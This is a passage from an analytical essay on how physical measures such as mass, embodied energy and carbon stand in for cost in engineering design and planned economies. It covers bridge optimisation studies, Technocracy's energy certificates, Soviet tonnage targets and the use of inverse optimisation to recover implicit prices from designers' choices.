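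Christensen (1989), in *Historical Roots for Ecological Economics*, gives the energy theorists some support. Modern production theory tends to treat labour, capital and materials as separate contributors that can replace one another, but the nineteenth-century economist Nassau Senior pointed out that doubling the workers and machines in a cotton mill yields hardly any more cloth without more cotton. His example shows that production obeys physical limits. It also counts against measuring cost by energy alone, because the mill needed cotton as well as coal.

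Costanza later took a more modest position, preferring the term "energy cost" to "energy value". In a market that works well, price tends towards cost, so a good measure of cost will usually follow prices. Costanza kept the measure because it can also pick up costs that markets leave out, such as damage to nature.

Costanza's former teacher, the ecologist Howard Odum, thought the correlation could not be right, for nearly the opposite reason to the economists'. He believed that money left out too much to agree with true value. His own measure, emergy, traces every product back to the sunlight that nature and industry used to make it, so a joule of coal counts for far more than a joule of sunshine. Odum (1991) recommended it for public policy because it rests on "unchanging physical measures". In Hayek's view, an unchanging measure would be useless for most economic decisions, because they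 involve responding to changes such as a shortage of tin. Other reformers wanted to go further and issue money in units of energy.

### Why buildings agree and materials don't

Calculating embodied energy is slow, but every project already has a cost estimate, so builders would benefit from a reliable formula for converting cost into energy. Langston and Langston found that energy and cost were strongly correlated across their 30 Melbourne buildings, and reported that this held independently of floor area. Dixit and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found much the same for whole buildings, though the correlation was often weaker for single materials. In one of those studies, of 20 Australian schools, life-cycle cost explained nearly 70% of the variation in life-cycle energy use.

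The energy embodied in the construction of the Melbourne buildings varies by a factor of 48, partly because they range in size from a library of 249 m² to an apartment block of 18,821 m². Per square metre, it varies only from about 14 to 26 GJ.

Averaging explains more. A building is a mixture of dozens of materials and trades, some with high energy per dollar and some with low. Suppose a budget is spread evenly over 25 items whose energy per dollar varies independently by 64%, as it did between American industries. The energy per dollar of the whole building then varies by only

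64% / √25 ≈ 13%

A designer choosing between a steel floor and a concrete one is comparing only one or two materials, though, so the full 64% applies.

Dixit and colleagues also studied five buildings at Texas A&M University. Within each building, cost explained 57 to 86% of the variation in energy between groups of materials. When they compared energy per kilogram with cost per kilogram, the R² rose to nearly 1.00, but some of that agreement was built in because they calculated the energy from the buildings' cost records. Flashing, a thin metal strip, has more than four times the energy per kilogram of any other material on the list and probably determines the slope of the fitted line almost alone. The list also gives structural steel about the same energy per kilogram as concrete, which is hard to believe.

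The estimates also depended heavily on the method of calculation. Using a separate energy figure for each major material, instead of one average for the construction industry, raised the estimated energy of the five buildings to between 1.6 and 2.6 times its previous value.

### Bridges and beams, optimised twice

A direct way to test embodied energy as a measure of cost is to optimise the same structure once for energy and once for money. Yeo and Gabbai (2011), in *Sustainable Design of Reinforced Concrete Structures through Embodied Energy Optimization*, did this for a rectangular concrete beam that had to reach a fixed strength. The minimum-energy beam had about 10% less embodied energy than the cheapest one and cost about 5% more.

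Martí, García-Segura and Yepes (2016), in *Structural design of precast-prestressed concrete U-beam road bridges based on embodied energy*, tried a larger problem. Their optimizer could change 41 features of a road bridge, including the depth of the beams, the slope of their sides, the grade of concrete and the amount of reinforcing steel. It designed bridges with five spans from 20 to 40 metres. The energy figures came from a Catalan construction database, and the prices came from that database and a survey of Spanish contractors. The penalty in the table is calculated from their published curves for the cost and energy of the designs.

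| Span | Cost of the cheapest bridge | Cost penalty of minimising energy | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | €50,400 | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| 30 m | €81,600 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 40 m | €122,600 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

The curves don't pass exactly through every design, and an error of a few hundred euros would be a large part of these penalties, but the penalties are clearly small. Optimising at all mattered more than the choice of objective, since the minimum-energy bridge with a 30-metre span embodied about 24% less energy than a real bridge of the same span on a Spanish motorway.

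Embodied energy works well in place of cost here because the optimizer mostly trades concrete against steel. The cost of such a bridge is roughly the sum of each material's amount times its price, and its embodied energy is the same sum with energy per unit in place of price. The best mix of the two materials therefore depends on the ratio between their prices, or between their energies per unit. The ratio of concrete to steel is higher in price than in energy, so the minimum-energy bridges used more concrete and about a quarter less reinforcement in the deck slab than the minimum-cost ones. As with the wings in Johnson's airliners, cost rises slowly near the optimum, so a slightly wrong ratio adds little to it.

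A proxy does much more harm when its ratio is badly wrong. *Structural design of reinforced concrete frames for minimum amount of concrete or embodied carbon* (Mergos, 2024) tests the common habit of minimising concrete to cut carbon emissions. Embodied carbon is the greenhouse gas released in producing and building something, usually expressed as an equivalent mass of carbon dioxide. Mergos checked every possible combination of beam and column sizes for six building frames, each with between 100 and about 280,000 combinations.

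Whether the frame with the least concrete also had the least carbon depended on R, the carbon released per kilogram of steel divided by that per kilogram of concrete. When R was 10 or less, the frame with the least concrete had practically the least carbon. At an R of 20 it released on average 10% more than the lowest-carbon frame, at 40 it released 20% more, and at 80 it released 40% more.

A hypothetical slim frame uses 100 tonnes of concrete and 8 tonnes of steel, and a stout one uses 150 tonnes of concrete and 4 tonnes of steel. Mergos gives typical British figures of 0.10 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram of concrete and 0.76 per kilogram of steel, so R, the ratio of steel's figure to concrete's, is 7.6. The slim frame then releases 16.1 tonnes and the stout one 18.0. With concrete made from low-carbon cement at 0.056 and steel at the world average of 1.96, R is 35, and the slim frame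 releases 21.3 tonnes and the stout one 16.2. Minimising concrete selects the slim frame in both cases, even though it releases more carbon dioxide in the second.

Cleaner cement makes concrete volume a worse guide to carbon, just as a smelter closure makes mass a worse guide to the cost of a titanium bracket. Mergos reports values of R from 2 to 80 for different materials and production methods around the world, so an engineer needs current figures from suppliers to know whether concrete volume is still a good guide.

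Mergos reviewed earlier studies and found that the design with the lowest cost is usually close to the one with the lowest environmental impact, and that designing for impact reduces it by up to about 20% more than designing for cost does. Yeo and Potra (2013), in *Sustainable Design of Reinforced Concrete Structures through CO2 Emission Optimization*, suggest that the difference could be larger in high-rise buildings, whose members mostly carry heavy compression.

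### Saving energy on purpose

Most engineers who now calculate embodied energy or carbon want to reduce it for its own sake, which changes the meaning of the cost penalty. On the 30-metre bridge, minimising energy costs about €1,480 extra and saves about 14,200 kilowatt-hours. The €1,480 is a loss if energy was only a stand-in for money, but a client who wants to save energy pays about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour saved and can compare that with the cost of saving energy elsewhere, perhaps by insulating an office.

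Embodied energy works as a stand-in for price if it leads to cheap designs, even if the energy figures are inaccurate. As an environmental measure, it has to reflect environmental effects accurately, and agreement with cost is no evidence that it does. Dixit and colleagues hope that the link between energy and cost will correct the belief that greener buildings must be more expensive. It might, but across whole buildings the link may exist only because smaller buildings use less of everything.

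Minimising energy and minimising carbon can also lead to different designs. Martí and colleagues note that minimising carbon dioxide for the same type of bridge led to designs with weaker concrete, while minimising energy did not clearly do so. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself as well as from the fuel, so concrete looks worse by carbon than by energy.

Recent comparisons tend to report carbon and money separately. Paknahad assesses both for three kinds of concrete office floor, with spans from 4 to 14 metres. SteelConstruction.info's *Costing Steelwork 35*, a steel-industry guide with prices from the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, compares six structural systems for buildings with columns 6 to 12 metres apart. It reports the carbon released up to the end of construction and separately ranks the systems by cost. Concrete did slightly better on carbon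 with columns 6 metres apart, and steel did clearly better beyond 8 metres. This result favours the publisher's industry, but the calculations follow standard British guidance. If the cheapest system is not the one with the least carbon, a developer still has to decide how much to pay to avoid a tonne of carbon.

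## Energy certificates and output in tonnes: physical units for a whole economy

Costanza and Odum measured embodied energy in economies that used money. Half a century earlier, an American movement called technocracy had proposed abolishing money and keeping a whole continent's accounts in energy. No country tried its plan, but the Soviet Union set factory output targets in tonnes, metres and pieces for decades, and historians have recorded how this affected the goods.

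### Howard Scott's energy survey

Howard Scott settled in New York in 1918 and joined the circle around the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought businessmen held back production to keep prices up and engineers should run industry instead. In 1919 Scott and others from the circle founded the Technical Alliance to measure how much energy American industry used and how much it wasted. The group broke up in 1921, partly because Veblen's followers wanted political action rather than research.

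The Depression gave Scott a second chance, and in 1932 he resumed the survey at Columbia University with Walter Rautenstrauch, an industrial engineer, and M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist who later became famous for predicting that US oil production would peak around 1970. Time's *Science* section reported that three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen were doing the work. They had charts of about 50 industries ready to display and, according to Time, promised 3,000. Columbia soon ended the connection and the group split. Scott and Hubbert carried on as Technocracy Inc.

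Ackerman, Ward and colleagues (1933), in *Introduction to Technocracy*, explain why the movement counted energy. One person can do at most about 1.5 million foot-pounds of work in an eight-hour day, or 0.57 kilowatt-hours (kWh). They doubted that any society before modern machinery had used more than 2,000 kilocalories per person per day besides food. Engines had removed that limit, so the technocrats believed the remaining problem was how to distribute the goods.

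In 1933 Scott was still saying that technocracy "proposes no solution". According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, he and his associates came up with an energy scrip only when pressed. The full design appeared in the movement's textbook in 1934. McCabe (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of the Hubbert Curve*, names Hubbert as the textbook's writer.

### How an energy certificate works

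In Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course*, a board of about 100 directors decides how much energy North America can use over the next two years. It subtracts the energy needed for new factories, roads, schools, hospitals, local transport and the care of children. The rest is for consumer goods and is divided equally among all adults. In the textbook's example, each share is 100,000 kilocalories a day, which is about 116 kWh, or the energy in three and a half US gallons of petrol.

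The charge for a good is the energy that went into making it:

charge per item = energy used in a period / items made in that period

In practice the charge would be an average for a batch or a model, according to the *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to Lesson 21* (2010), written by a follower of the movement. It also leaves out the workers' effort. Fezer (1938) justifies this omission in *The Energy Certificate*, a pamphlet for the movement, by saying that human energy is less than 2% of the total.

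In Fezer's example, a blast-furnace worker with 13,090 units left buys a pair of shoes for 23 and has 13,067 afterwards. The worker signs a certificate that already carries a registration number, region and exact job, and a machine adds the time of the sale and a code for men's low shoes, size 11, width E. Nobody else can use the certificate, so nobody can steal it, gamble it away or offer it as a bribe, and nobody can collect enough of them to control an industry.

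Certificates also expire at the end of the two years. If people could save them, they could demand goods in one period that the planners had budgeted for in another. Suppose the ceiling equals the energy in four billion tons of coal, and people buy only enough to use three billion. The remaining billion tons stay in the ground and the unspent certificates expire. Technocracy Inc. chose two years because one full cycle of the continent's production, including the growth of Cuban sugar cane, takes a little more than a year.

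Used certificates go to a central office, which counts each day's sales by product, region, occupation, age and sex. It also receives figures on stocks and on how fast each plant is running. Technocracy Inc. compares the result to the instrument panel of a power station. Factories then produce goods as fast as people consume them.

Engineers in this economy would design for the least energy per unit of service. The textbook's example is a car tyre, with energy in arbitrary units.

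| Tyre life | Energy to make it | Energy per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 miles | 100 | 5 |
| 30,000 miles | 120 | 4 |
| 100,000 miles | 600 | 6 |

The 30,000-mile tyre is best. A lorry firm would do the same sum in dollars, and would choose the same tyre if the three tyres' prices were roughly in proportion to their energy. The textbook's razor blade example is weaker because it assumes that a blade lasting three years is as easy to make as one lasting three days. If so, more than 99% of the country's blade factories could close.

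The same rule favours running machines around the clock, because a machine that runs longer spreads the energy used to build it over more products. Technocracy Inc. therefore wanted to divide workers into seven groups with staggered days off, and to run shifts through the night. A night shift uses hardly any more energy than a day shift, so an energy total does not reflect people's dislike of working at night.

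### Two saucepans with the same energy cost

Suppose a copper saucepan and a steel one each take 20 kWh to make. Three million households would choose copper at that charge, but there is only enough copper for one million pans. In a market, the price of copper would rise, as tin's does in Hayek's example, until only a million households still wanted the copper pan. Under the certificate system, an energy cost changes only when the process changes, so both pans would still cost 20 units and the copper ones would go to whoever got to the shop first.

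The sales records would show that a million copper pans sold and that the stock ran out, but not how many households wanted a copper pan but bought a steel one. Planners could count those households with a waiting list, but they could not learn from it whether the copper would be more useful in an electric motor.

Energy does reflect one kind of scarcity, since poorer ore takes more energy to mine and refine. Suppose each copper pan needs a kilogram of copper, which accounts for 15 of the pan's 20 kWh when it comes from good ore. The good ore runs out after a million pans, and the next two million kilograms take 60 kWh each. Three million pans then take 150 million kWh, so under the formula every pan is priced at the average of 50 kWh, although each pan made from the poor ore takes 65. A household that would choose copper at 50 kWh but steel if copper were priced at 65 gets a copper pan,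 and the continent uses 65 kWh to supply it. A market price would tend towards the cost of the last pan, which is 65 kWh.

The system works much better when only demand differs. If a red chair and a blue chair take the same energy and the same plentiful materials, and the blue one outsells the red five to one, the factory can see this in its sales records and paint more chairs blue. The charges can stay the same, because an extra blue chair takes no more energy or materials to make than an extra red one.

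Technocracy Inc. expected that the copper problem would not arise, because the equal income would be larger than most people could conveniently spend. Fezer compares goods in such an economy to air, which nobody trades because there is plenty for everyone. He also says the scheme does not apply to a society living under scarcity, or to an area that depends too heavily on others for energy and resources. North America has abundant coal and iron, but it mined hardly any tin, so even the continent the technocrats had in mind did not clearly meet these conditions.

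Abundance would also stop the certificate from influencing what people buy. People with more units than they can spend have no reason to care whether a pan is charged at 20 units or 50. The charge would matter to them only if units were scarce, which Fezer rules out, so the certificates would serve only as a very detailed record of sales.

Later followers moved towards rationing by permission. The 2010 supplement proposes a "consumer profile" that matches each person to suitable goods. A hunter's profile would allow a gun and ammunition, a pilot's would allow flying, and a gardener's would provide a home with garden space. The profiles are partly meant to stop scarcity and trading from returning. Planners could use them to reserve copper pans for professional cooks, but they would then be allocating copper by judging who should have it, without using the energy figure.

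A reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review argued in 1933 that a currency based on energy could not be stable, because it would lose exchange value as industrial methods improved, and that Scott cancelled the certificates at short intervals for this reason. The certificates would seem to gain value instead, since if a pair of shoes takes 23 units one year and 18 the next, each unit buys more shoes. The reviewer was still right about the instability. Technocracy Inc. criticised money because prices might change during the year, but energy charges would also change whenever a factory improved its process. Frederick Soddy, a chemist whose economic writing the movement recommended to its students, also spoke against energy certificates in 1933.

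Leaving out human effort would also cause shortages. An eight-hour day of labour, counted as physical work, equals the energy in about a sixtieth of a gallon of petrol. A coat that takes a tailor 40 hours by hand would therefore cost less than a machine-made one if the machines used more electricity. Many people would order the tailored coat, and there would not be enough tailors. Costanza and Herendeen found that energy followed prices far better once they counted labour, but they had to use household spending to count it.

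*Technocracy Study Course* treats these as problems that engineers could solve, with the Bell telephone system as the model. In *The Design* (2010), an online edition of its chapter on organisation, Bell's engineers choose between two circuits by testing both and keeping the one that works better. Engineers do work this way, and they can because they already know what the circuit is for. They cannot find out by testing whether the copper should go into telephone lines or saucepans.

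### Energy as money since the 1930s

Later proposals mostly tie some of the functions of money to energy and leave ordinary prices in place. *Energising Money*, a report that the British think tank nef published in the years after the 2008 banking crisis, sorts dozens of them into types. In a "debit" scheme, people pay in advance for units of energy and hold them like a bank deposit, which protects them from rising energy prices. In a "credit" scheme, a producer of renewable energy pays for new equipment with vouchers that local shops accept and the producer eventually redeems. Bakers in such a scheme still set the price of a loaf of bread, regardless of how much energy went into it. The report also suggests a stable international unit of value based on renewable kilowatt-hours. This would be closer to the technocrats' idea, but it would still be a reference for prices rather than a replacement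 for them.

The best-known recent advocate of energy as money is Elon Musk, whose grandfather Joshua Haldeman was a leader of Technocracy Inc. in Canada. In late 2025 Musk called energy the true currency and predicted that money would eventually stop mattering. He also praised the cryptocurrency Bitcoin for being based on energy. Bitcoin is tied to energy much more loosely than the certificate is. Computers use electricity to compete for new coins, but a coin does not entitle its owner to any electricity, and its price in dollars or kilowatt-hours changes with demand.

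### Soviet output in tonnes

The Soviet Union kept money, wages, prices and rouble accounts, but from the late 1920s planners told factories what to produce, and a manager's bonus depended heavily on meeting the output target. Planners could set targets in tonnes for steel, metres for cloth and pairs for shoes, and they often used roubles for a mixture of products.

The economic historian Alec Nove collected examples of the effects in *An Economic History of the USSR* (1969). Steel mills made sheet too heavy because their plans were in tonnes, so an order for thin sheet put a mill's plan at risk. Lorries made pointless journeys to meet targets in tonne-kilometres. Nove's later book *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) adds window glass that was too heavy and paper that was too thick, again because the plans were in tonnes.

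A simple calculation explains the mill's behaviour. Sheet steel one millimetre thick weighs 7.85 kg per square metre. Suppose the plan is 10,000 tonnes.

| Thickness | Weight per square metre | Area the mill must roll to meet the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 7.85 kg | 1.27 million m² |
| 2 mm | 15.7 kg | 637,000 m² |
| 3 mm | 23.6 kg | 425,000 m² |

Thin sheet also needs more passes through the rollers, so a mill that accepts orders for it takes much longer to reach its target in tonnes. If the planners set the target in square metres instead, the mill gains by rolling thin sheet, because 10,000 tonnes of steel yields three times as much area at 1 mm as at 3 mm. Customers who need thick plate then have trouble getting it.

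Soviet statistics reported the output of some heavy machinery, such as machines for steelworks, in thousands of tonnes, so a lighter press that did the same work would have reduced its maker's recorded output. Officials often complained that domestic machines weighed more than foreign ones.

Some of the famous stories are less reliable. Nikita Khrushchev complained in a 1959 speech that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans were in tonnes. He was in a position to know, but he was also making a political argument. The story of a factory that meets its target with one gigantic nail comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. The cartoon was funny because readers recognised the incentive, but it is not evidence that any factory did this.

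Targets set in money could distort designs as well. Khrushchev also complained about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way for furniture makers to meet a target in roubles. In *Overcentralization in Economic Administration*, a study of Hungarian light industry in the 1950s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai found that factories judged by the total value of their production had a reason to choose expensive materials, which raised the value of each item without any extra work. Officials had fixed the prices in both cases, so a higher output value did not show that customers thought the product was worth the extra money.

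The amount of material all this wasted is difficult to measure. In *The Socialist System* (1992), Kornai presents figures from around 1980 in which the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies used more than twice as much steel per dollar of national output as Western European countries did. Those figures also reflect heavy industry's large share of the socialist economies, and they depend on uncertain conversions into dollars. Overweight products probably account for part of the gap, but the comparison does not show how much.

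### Minimising mass and rewarding it

An engineer who minimises the mass of a floor panel and a mill manager who works to a target in tonnes both use kilograms, but they use them for opposite purposes. The engineer's problem is

minimise m, subject to stiffness S ≥ S₀

where S₀ is the stiffness that the job needs. Mass stands in for cost here, and the requirement describes what the panel is good for. In the mill manager's problem, mass stands in for the benefit:

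maximise m, subject to the steel, labour and machine time available

A panel that is stiff enough at 2 mm weighs 50% more at 3 mm and, by Ashby's formula, is about 3.4 times as stiff. The engineer rejects the thicker panel because the extra steel costs money and the extra stiffness is of no use, but the mill prefers it because the extra steel counts as output.

An engineer who minimises a panel's weight also needs a requirement for the panel to meet, because without one the minimum would be no panel at all. Soviet plans had requirements too, including technical standards and lists of sizes to make, but a target in tonnes gave managers a reason to neglect them, and customers could do little about it. Kornai's *Economics of Shortage* (1980) explains that when buyers often cannot find what they need, they take whatever is available, which Kornai calls forced substitution. A factory that needs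 2 mm sheet accepts 3 mm because the alternative is to stop work. In a market with competing suppliers, the factory could refuse the thicker sheet, and the mill would have to change its product or lose the sale.

Planners tried to improve the targets by adding others for cost, quality and material savings, but somebody had to supply a figure for each. To reward a factory for saving steel, for example, planners had to decide how much steel each machine should contain. The people who knew this best worked in the factory, which gained from a generous allowance.

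Mass also fails differently as a design objective than as a production target. An aircraft or rocket designed for minimum weight may cost too much, as in the studies by Johnson and by Braun and colleagues, but it still has to carry its load because the optimization includes that requirement as a constraint. A producer can fully meet a plan set in tonnes with sheet that is the wrong thickness for its users.

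## How much economic knowledge a physical objective still carries

An engineer who minimises mass alone never has to decide what a kilogram is worth. When several quantities matter, the usual method is to minimise a weighted sum,

J = w₁·q₁ + w₂·q₂ + …

where each q is a quantity, such as mass or energy use, and each w is its weight. TU Delft's *Multi-objective optimization*, a page of teaching material, notes that this method generally needs quantities in comparable units. The weights can do the converting. If the objective is mass in kilograms plus four times the energy use in kilowatt-hours a week, an optimizer will accept up to four extra kilograms to save one weekly kilowatt-hour. Four kilograms per kilowatt-hour is a relative price, although no money appears in it. NASA's exchange rates for life-support equipment and the weights in chip design work in the same way.

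A weight in the objective can come from market prices, from physics, as NASA's rate for power does, or from an engineer picking a number that gives sensible designs. When someone sets the weights with costs in mind, the objective includes part of that economic knowledge in physical units.

### Recovering a weight from one choice

Anyone who can see the available designs and the one an engineer picked can often work out the weight. Suppose the best possible refrigerators for a camper van all satisfy

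mass × energy = 100

with mass in kilograms and energy in kilowatt-hours a week, because thicker insulation saves electricity. The engineer picks the one with a mass of 20 and an energy use of 5.

If the engineer was minimising mass + w × energy, then replacing energy with 100/m gives

J = m + 100·w/m

which is smallest when w = m²/100. A mass of 20 therefore means that w = 4. At that weight the chosen refrigerator scores 20 + 4 × 5 = 40, while a 16 kg model and a 25 kg model both score 41.

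The choice of refrigerator gives only the ratio between the engineer's values for mass and energy use. An engineer who values a kilogram at $50 and a weekly kilowatt-hour at $200 would pick this refrigerator, and so would one who values them at $5 and $20. If the shop sells only the 16, 20 and 25 kg models, the choice gives only a range for that ratio, because the 20 kg model is the best of the three for any w between 3.2 and 5.

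Some choices don't fit any weight. Suppose the only models are 10 kg with 10 kWh, 16 kg with 8 kWh and 20 kg with 5 kWh. The 16 kg model beats the lightest only if w is at least 3, and beats the heaviest only if w is at most 1.33. Nobody who minimises a weighted sum would buy it, even though it is on the Pareto front. *Optimization Toolbox*, a software manual, illustrates this geometrically. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and the best design is where the line first touches the feasible region, which is never in a hollow of the boundary.

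An engineer might still choose that model to stay under a limit of 8.5 kWh. For a similar reason, *Integrating a human designer's preferences in Multidisciplinary Design Optimization* (Reverdy, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) treats constant weights as valid only over a small range of designs, because a designer cares a lot about a quantity that is far from its target and much less once it is close.

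### Inverse optimisation

The refrigerator calculation uses a general method called inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation starts with an objective and constraints and finds the best decision. Inverse optimisation starts with decisions already made and finds an objective, or constraints, that would make them the best or nearly the best (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*).

For smooth problems, *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) gives a condition for this, credited to Iyengar and Kang. At the chosen design, the slopes of the objectives, multiplied by their weights, must balance the slopes of the constraints that limit the design. The refrigerator's constraint is that mass × energy can't fall below 100. At 20 kg and 5 kWh, an extra kilogram raises that product by 5, and an extra kilowatt-hour raises it by 20. The weights on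 mass and energy must therefore be in the ratio 5 to 20, so a kilowatt-hour is again worth four kilograms.

Chan and colleagues also warn that the answer can be meaningless. If every weight is zero, all designs score the same and any choice is optimal, so analysts have to rule that case out, usually by fixing the overall scale of the weights.

Developers of a route planner for lorry drivers in the Swedish forest industry collected routes that drivers preferred and used them to work out weights for fuel cost, road quality, speed limits and safety. Medical researchers have done the same with past radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer, to find how those plans balanced competing treatment goals.

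*Examining the LEED Rating System Using Inverse Optimization* applies the method to 306 buildings certified under LEED, a North American green-building scheme. In the version studied, every design feature on the scheme's list earned one point, so a designer who cared only about points would have valued them all equally. In practice, designers' valuations differed, and cost was one of the factors, along with the type and size of the building and the level of certification. Their choices therefore depended partly on prices, even though the scheme's list doesn't include them.

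People also make choices that are not optimal under any weights. If the engineer had picked a 22 kg refrigerator that uses 5.5 kWh, the 20 kg one would have been better on both measures. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) reports that existing methods produce compromise weights in such cases. It instead looks for weights whose best design beats the observed one on every measure. For this refrigerator, any w between about 3.3 and 4.8 would work.

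### What the planners at a chemical plant wanted

The most detailed industrial test comes from a Dow chemical plant. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, studied a production line that makes eight products in a fixed order. Planners decide how many batches of each to make before moving to the next.

The researchers asked a planner what mattered and turned the answers into seven terms:

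- the cost of holding stock
- four penalties, for too little or too much stock at the start or end of a product's run
- a penalty for production cycles that are unusually long or short
- a penalty for gaps when the plant stands idle

They used 50 past plans to find the weights and another 20 to test them. For any set of weights, their software finds the best plan for each past situation and measures how much better it scores than the one the planners made. It then adjusts the weights to minimize the total shortfall, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

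Holding stock was the only term whose monetary cost the company knew directly, and its weight came out as zero. A model that minimised this cost alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. A planner confirmed to the researchers that nobody calculates holding costs when making a plan. The planners instead keep stocks within set ranges, and whoever sets those ranges has to consider what storage costs.

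The penalty for too little stock was far larger than the penalty for too much. The planner explained that running out can lose sales, while extra stock only costs money to store. The model measures stock in physical amounts, but the two penalty weights reflect a commercial judgement about customers.

The planner agreed with nine of the researchers' 11 interpretations and rejected two. One of the rejected interpretations concerned idle time. The weight on gaps was moderate, so the researchers inferred that planners trade idle time against stock levels, but planners almost never idle the plant on purpose. A few past plans contained short gaps for reasons nobody recorded, and the method had treated those gaps as choices.

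The researchers also let the weights differ between products, and some products mattered much more than others. This might reflect profit margins or important customers, both of which the planner mentioned, or forecasts for some products might have been regularly too low, so planners had learned to keep more of them. The plans alone don't show which explanation is right. The weights show which products the planners protected, but not what those products sold for or who bought them.

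A single known price can convert such ratios into amounts of money. Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, consider a site that can either make or buy some materials. The purchase prices are known but the production costs are hard to estimate, so they infer the costs from production plans. They tested the method on simulated plans. If a site with spare capacity makes a material when the market price is $8 and buys it when the price is $6, its production cost is probably between the two.

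### Past designs, catalogues and limits

Prices can also influence an optimizer whose objective has no weights. A learned optimizer usually trains on past designs, whose designers had budgets. *Generative Optimization* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because a tool for designing bicycles might use existing bicycles and customers' comments on them to infer requirements that its user forgot to state.

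The same tool could infer trade-offs that depend on prices. In Johnson's study of airliners, the cheapest wing to operate was more slender when fuel was more expensive. Wings designed in one period therefore roughly reflect how much fuel mattered relative to structure at that time. From dated designs spanning several decades, the tool could also learn that this balance changed. It would have trouble telling whether fuel had become more expensive or wing materials had improved, and it could not learn who sells fuel or how an airline buys it.

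A catalogue of available parts contains weaker evidence about prices. Suppose it lists two processors that draw the same power and fail equally often, but one runs twice as fast. Nobody would choose the slower one on those measures, so it probably costs less, although it may only be there for customers with old equipment. A system could learn from this which processor is likely to be cheaper, but not by how much. If the catalogue includes manufacturers' names or part numbers, the system could also learn who supplies what, which it could not learn from any set of weights.

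Limits can carry economic knowledge just as weights can. An engineer who minimises the refrigerator's mass while keeping energy use at or below 5 kWh will get the 20 kg model, exactly as with w = 4. If the limit came from a calculation about electricity bills, it carries the result of that calculation. Similarly, designers given a mass target from NASA's Goddard tool couldn't work out the budget behind it without the tool's formulas.

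Standards are a less reliable source of price information because they are written with other aims. *LEED 2009 Weightings Overview* reports that changes in market conditions helped prompt a new set of points for green buildings. But the points depend mainly on how much each feature reduces a building's environmental impact, so a system would learn more from them about environmental priorities than about prices.

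This applies to a system trained only on engineering data. A general-purpose language model, like the one CHICO-Agent uses to design chips, has been trained on a large amount of text about markets and purchasing, whatever its design objective contains.

### Two numbers for a wing

A design team can also do the economic analysis separately and give the optimizer only the result. *Life–Cycle Cost Multidisciplinary Optimization for Prandtl–Plane* (Morino, Bernardini and colleagues, 2004) takes this approach for a box-wing airliner, which has two pairs of wings joined at their tips to reduce drag. The aircraft was about the size of an Airbus A380 and would carry 622 passengers for 6,000 nautical miles.

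They estimated the aircraft's life-cycle cost over 20 years, including its purchase price, fuel, crew and maintenance. In their model, that cost is a linear function of the aircraft's empty weight and the fuel it uses. They designed only the wings, so the formula becomes

life-cycle cost = C₀ + $7,650 × kilograms of wing + $4,100 × kilograms of fuel

C₀ is the same for every design, so the best design depends only on the ratio of the other two numbers, which makes a kilogram of wing worth about 1.87 kg of fuel.

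Morino and colleagues separated the two tasks for a practical reason. Optimising the wing takes a lot of computing, while the cost estimate is quick but depends on things like the price of fuel, which can change from day to day. They could therefore optimise the wing for several ratios in advance and choose among the results when they had the costs. Their objective was

J = η × wing / 100 tonnes + (1 − η) × fuel / 150 tonnes

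and they ran it with η = 0.5 and η = 0.6. Equal weights of 0.5 don't make the two quantities equally important. Because the divisors differ, they make a kilogram of wing worth 1.5 kg of fuel, and η = 0.6 makes it worth 2.25 kg. The cost formula gives an η of about 0.554, which is between the two. (The paper prints 0.445, which appears to be the weight on fuel.)

The two runs gave nearly the same wing. The design for η = 0.6 was 350 kg lighter and needed 260 kg more fuel. By the cost formula, it was about $1.6 million cheaper over the aircraft's life, while the fuel term alone was about $660 million. It was also slightly better by the η = 0.5 objective, so the η = 0.5 run must have stopped just short of its best design. A 50% change in the relative price therefore made less difference than the optimizer's error, and an approximate ratio was good enough, as it was for Johnson's airliners.

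A much larger change in prices would need new runs. If the fuel term doubled to $8,200 per kilogram, η would fall to about 0.38, well outside the tested range.

### When two numbers are not enough

Any smooth cost function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so two numbers can be accurate when the candidates use the same materials and processes and are fairly similar in size. The straight lines in the study's graphs of cost against weight are not evidence for this, because the model calculates much of the cost by multiplying weights by a cost per pound.

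Those costs per pound came from the A380, and Morino and colleagues assumed they would also apply to a box wing. But by their figures, the A380's horizontal tail cost $720 per pound to manufacture and its wing $406, and the rear wing of a box-wing aircraft does part of a tail's job. The right figure for the new aircraft might be anywhere between the two, or higher, since no factory had built such a wing at that size. In *Parametric Analysis of Aircraft Wing Weight Using Low-Order Physics-Based Analysis*, Olson and Henricks raise a similar problem with weight. Formulas fitted to existing aircraft can stop being valid for new technologies and unusual shapes. Morino and colleagues avoided that problem by calculating the wing's structure from physics, but they couldn't do the same for its cost.

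A new material can make the lighter design cost more. Suppose an aluminium wing weighs 100 tonnes and a composite one weighs 80. At $7,650 per kilogram, the formula predicts a saving of $153 million. If composite raises the cost per kilogram to $10,000, the composite wing costs $35 million more, before counting any fuel it saves. A new process, such as casting one piece instead of bolting several together, causes the same problem by changing the cost per kilogram. Large design changes can also change the cost per unit, as when a chip's die grows and each extra square millimetre costs more.

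The number of aircraft sold also affects the two figures. The study assumed that Airbus would sell 1,000 A380s, so its estimated development cost of $11.69 billion came to about $12 million per aircraft. Airbus delivered 251, which raises the cost to about $47 million each. An optimizer that has only the ratio can't detect any of these changes, so someone has to notice them and recalculate the ratio.

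### Comparing the four kinds of objective

The table ranks the objectives by how much economic information they contain, from least to most.

| Objective | What the optimizer receives | What a system could learn about prices |
|---|---|---|
| One physical quantity | The quantity and the requirements | Nothing from the objective, though limits may imply some ratios |
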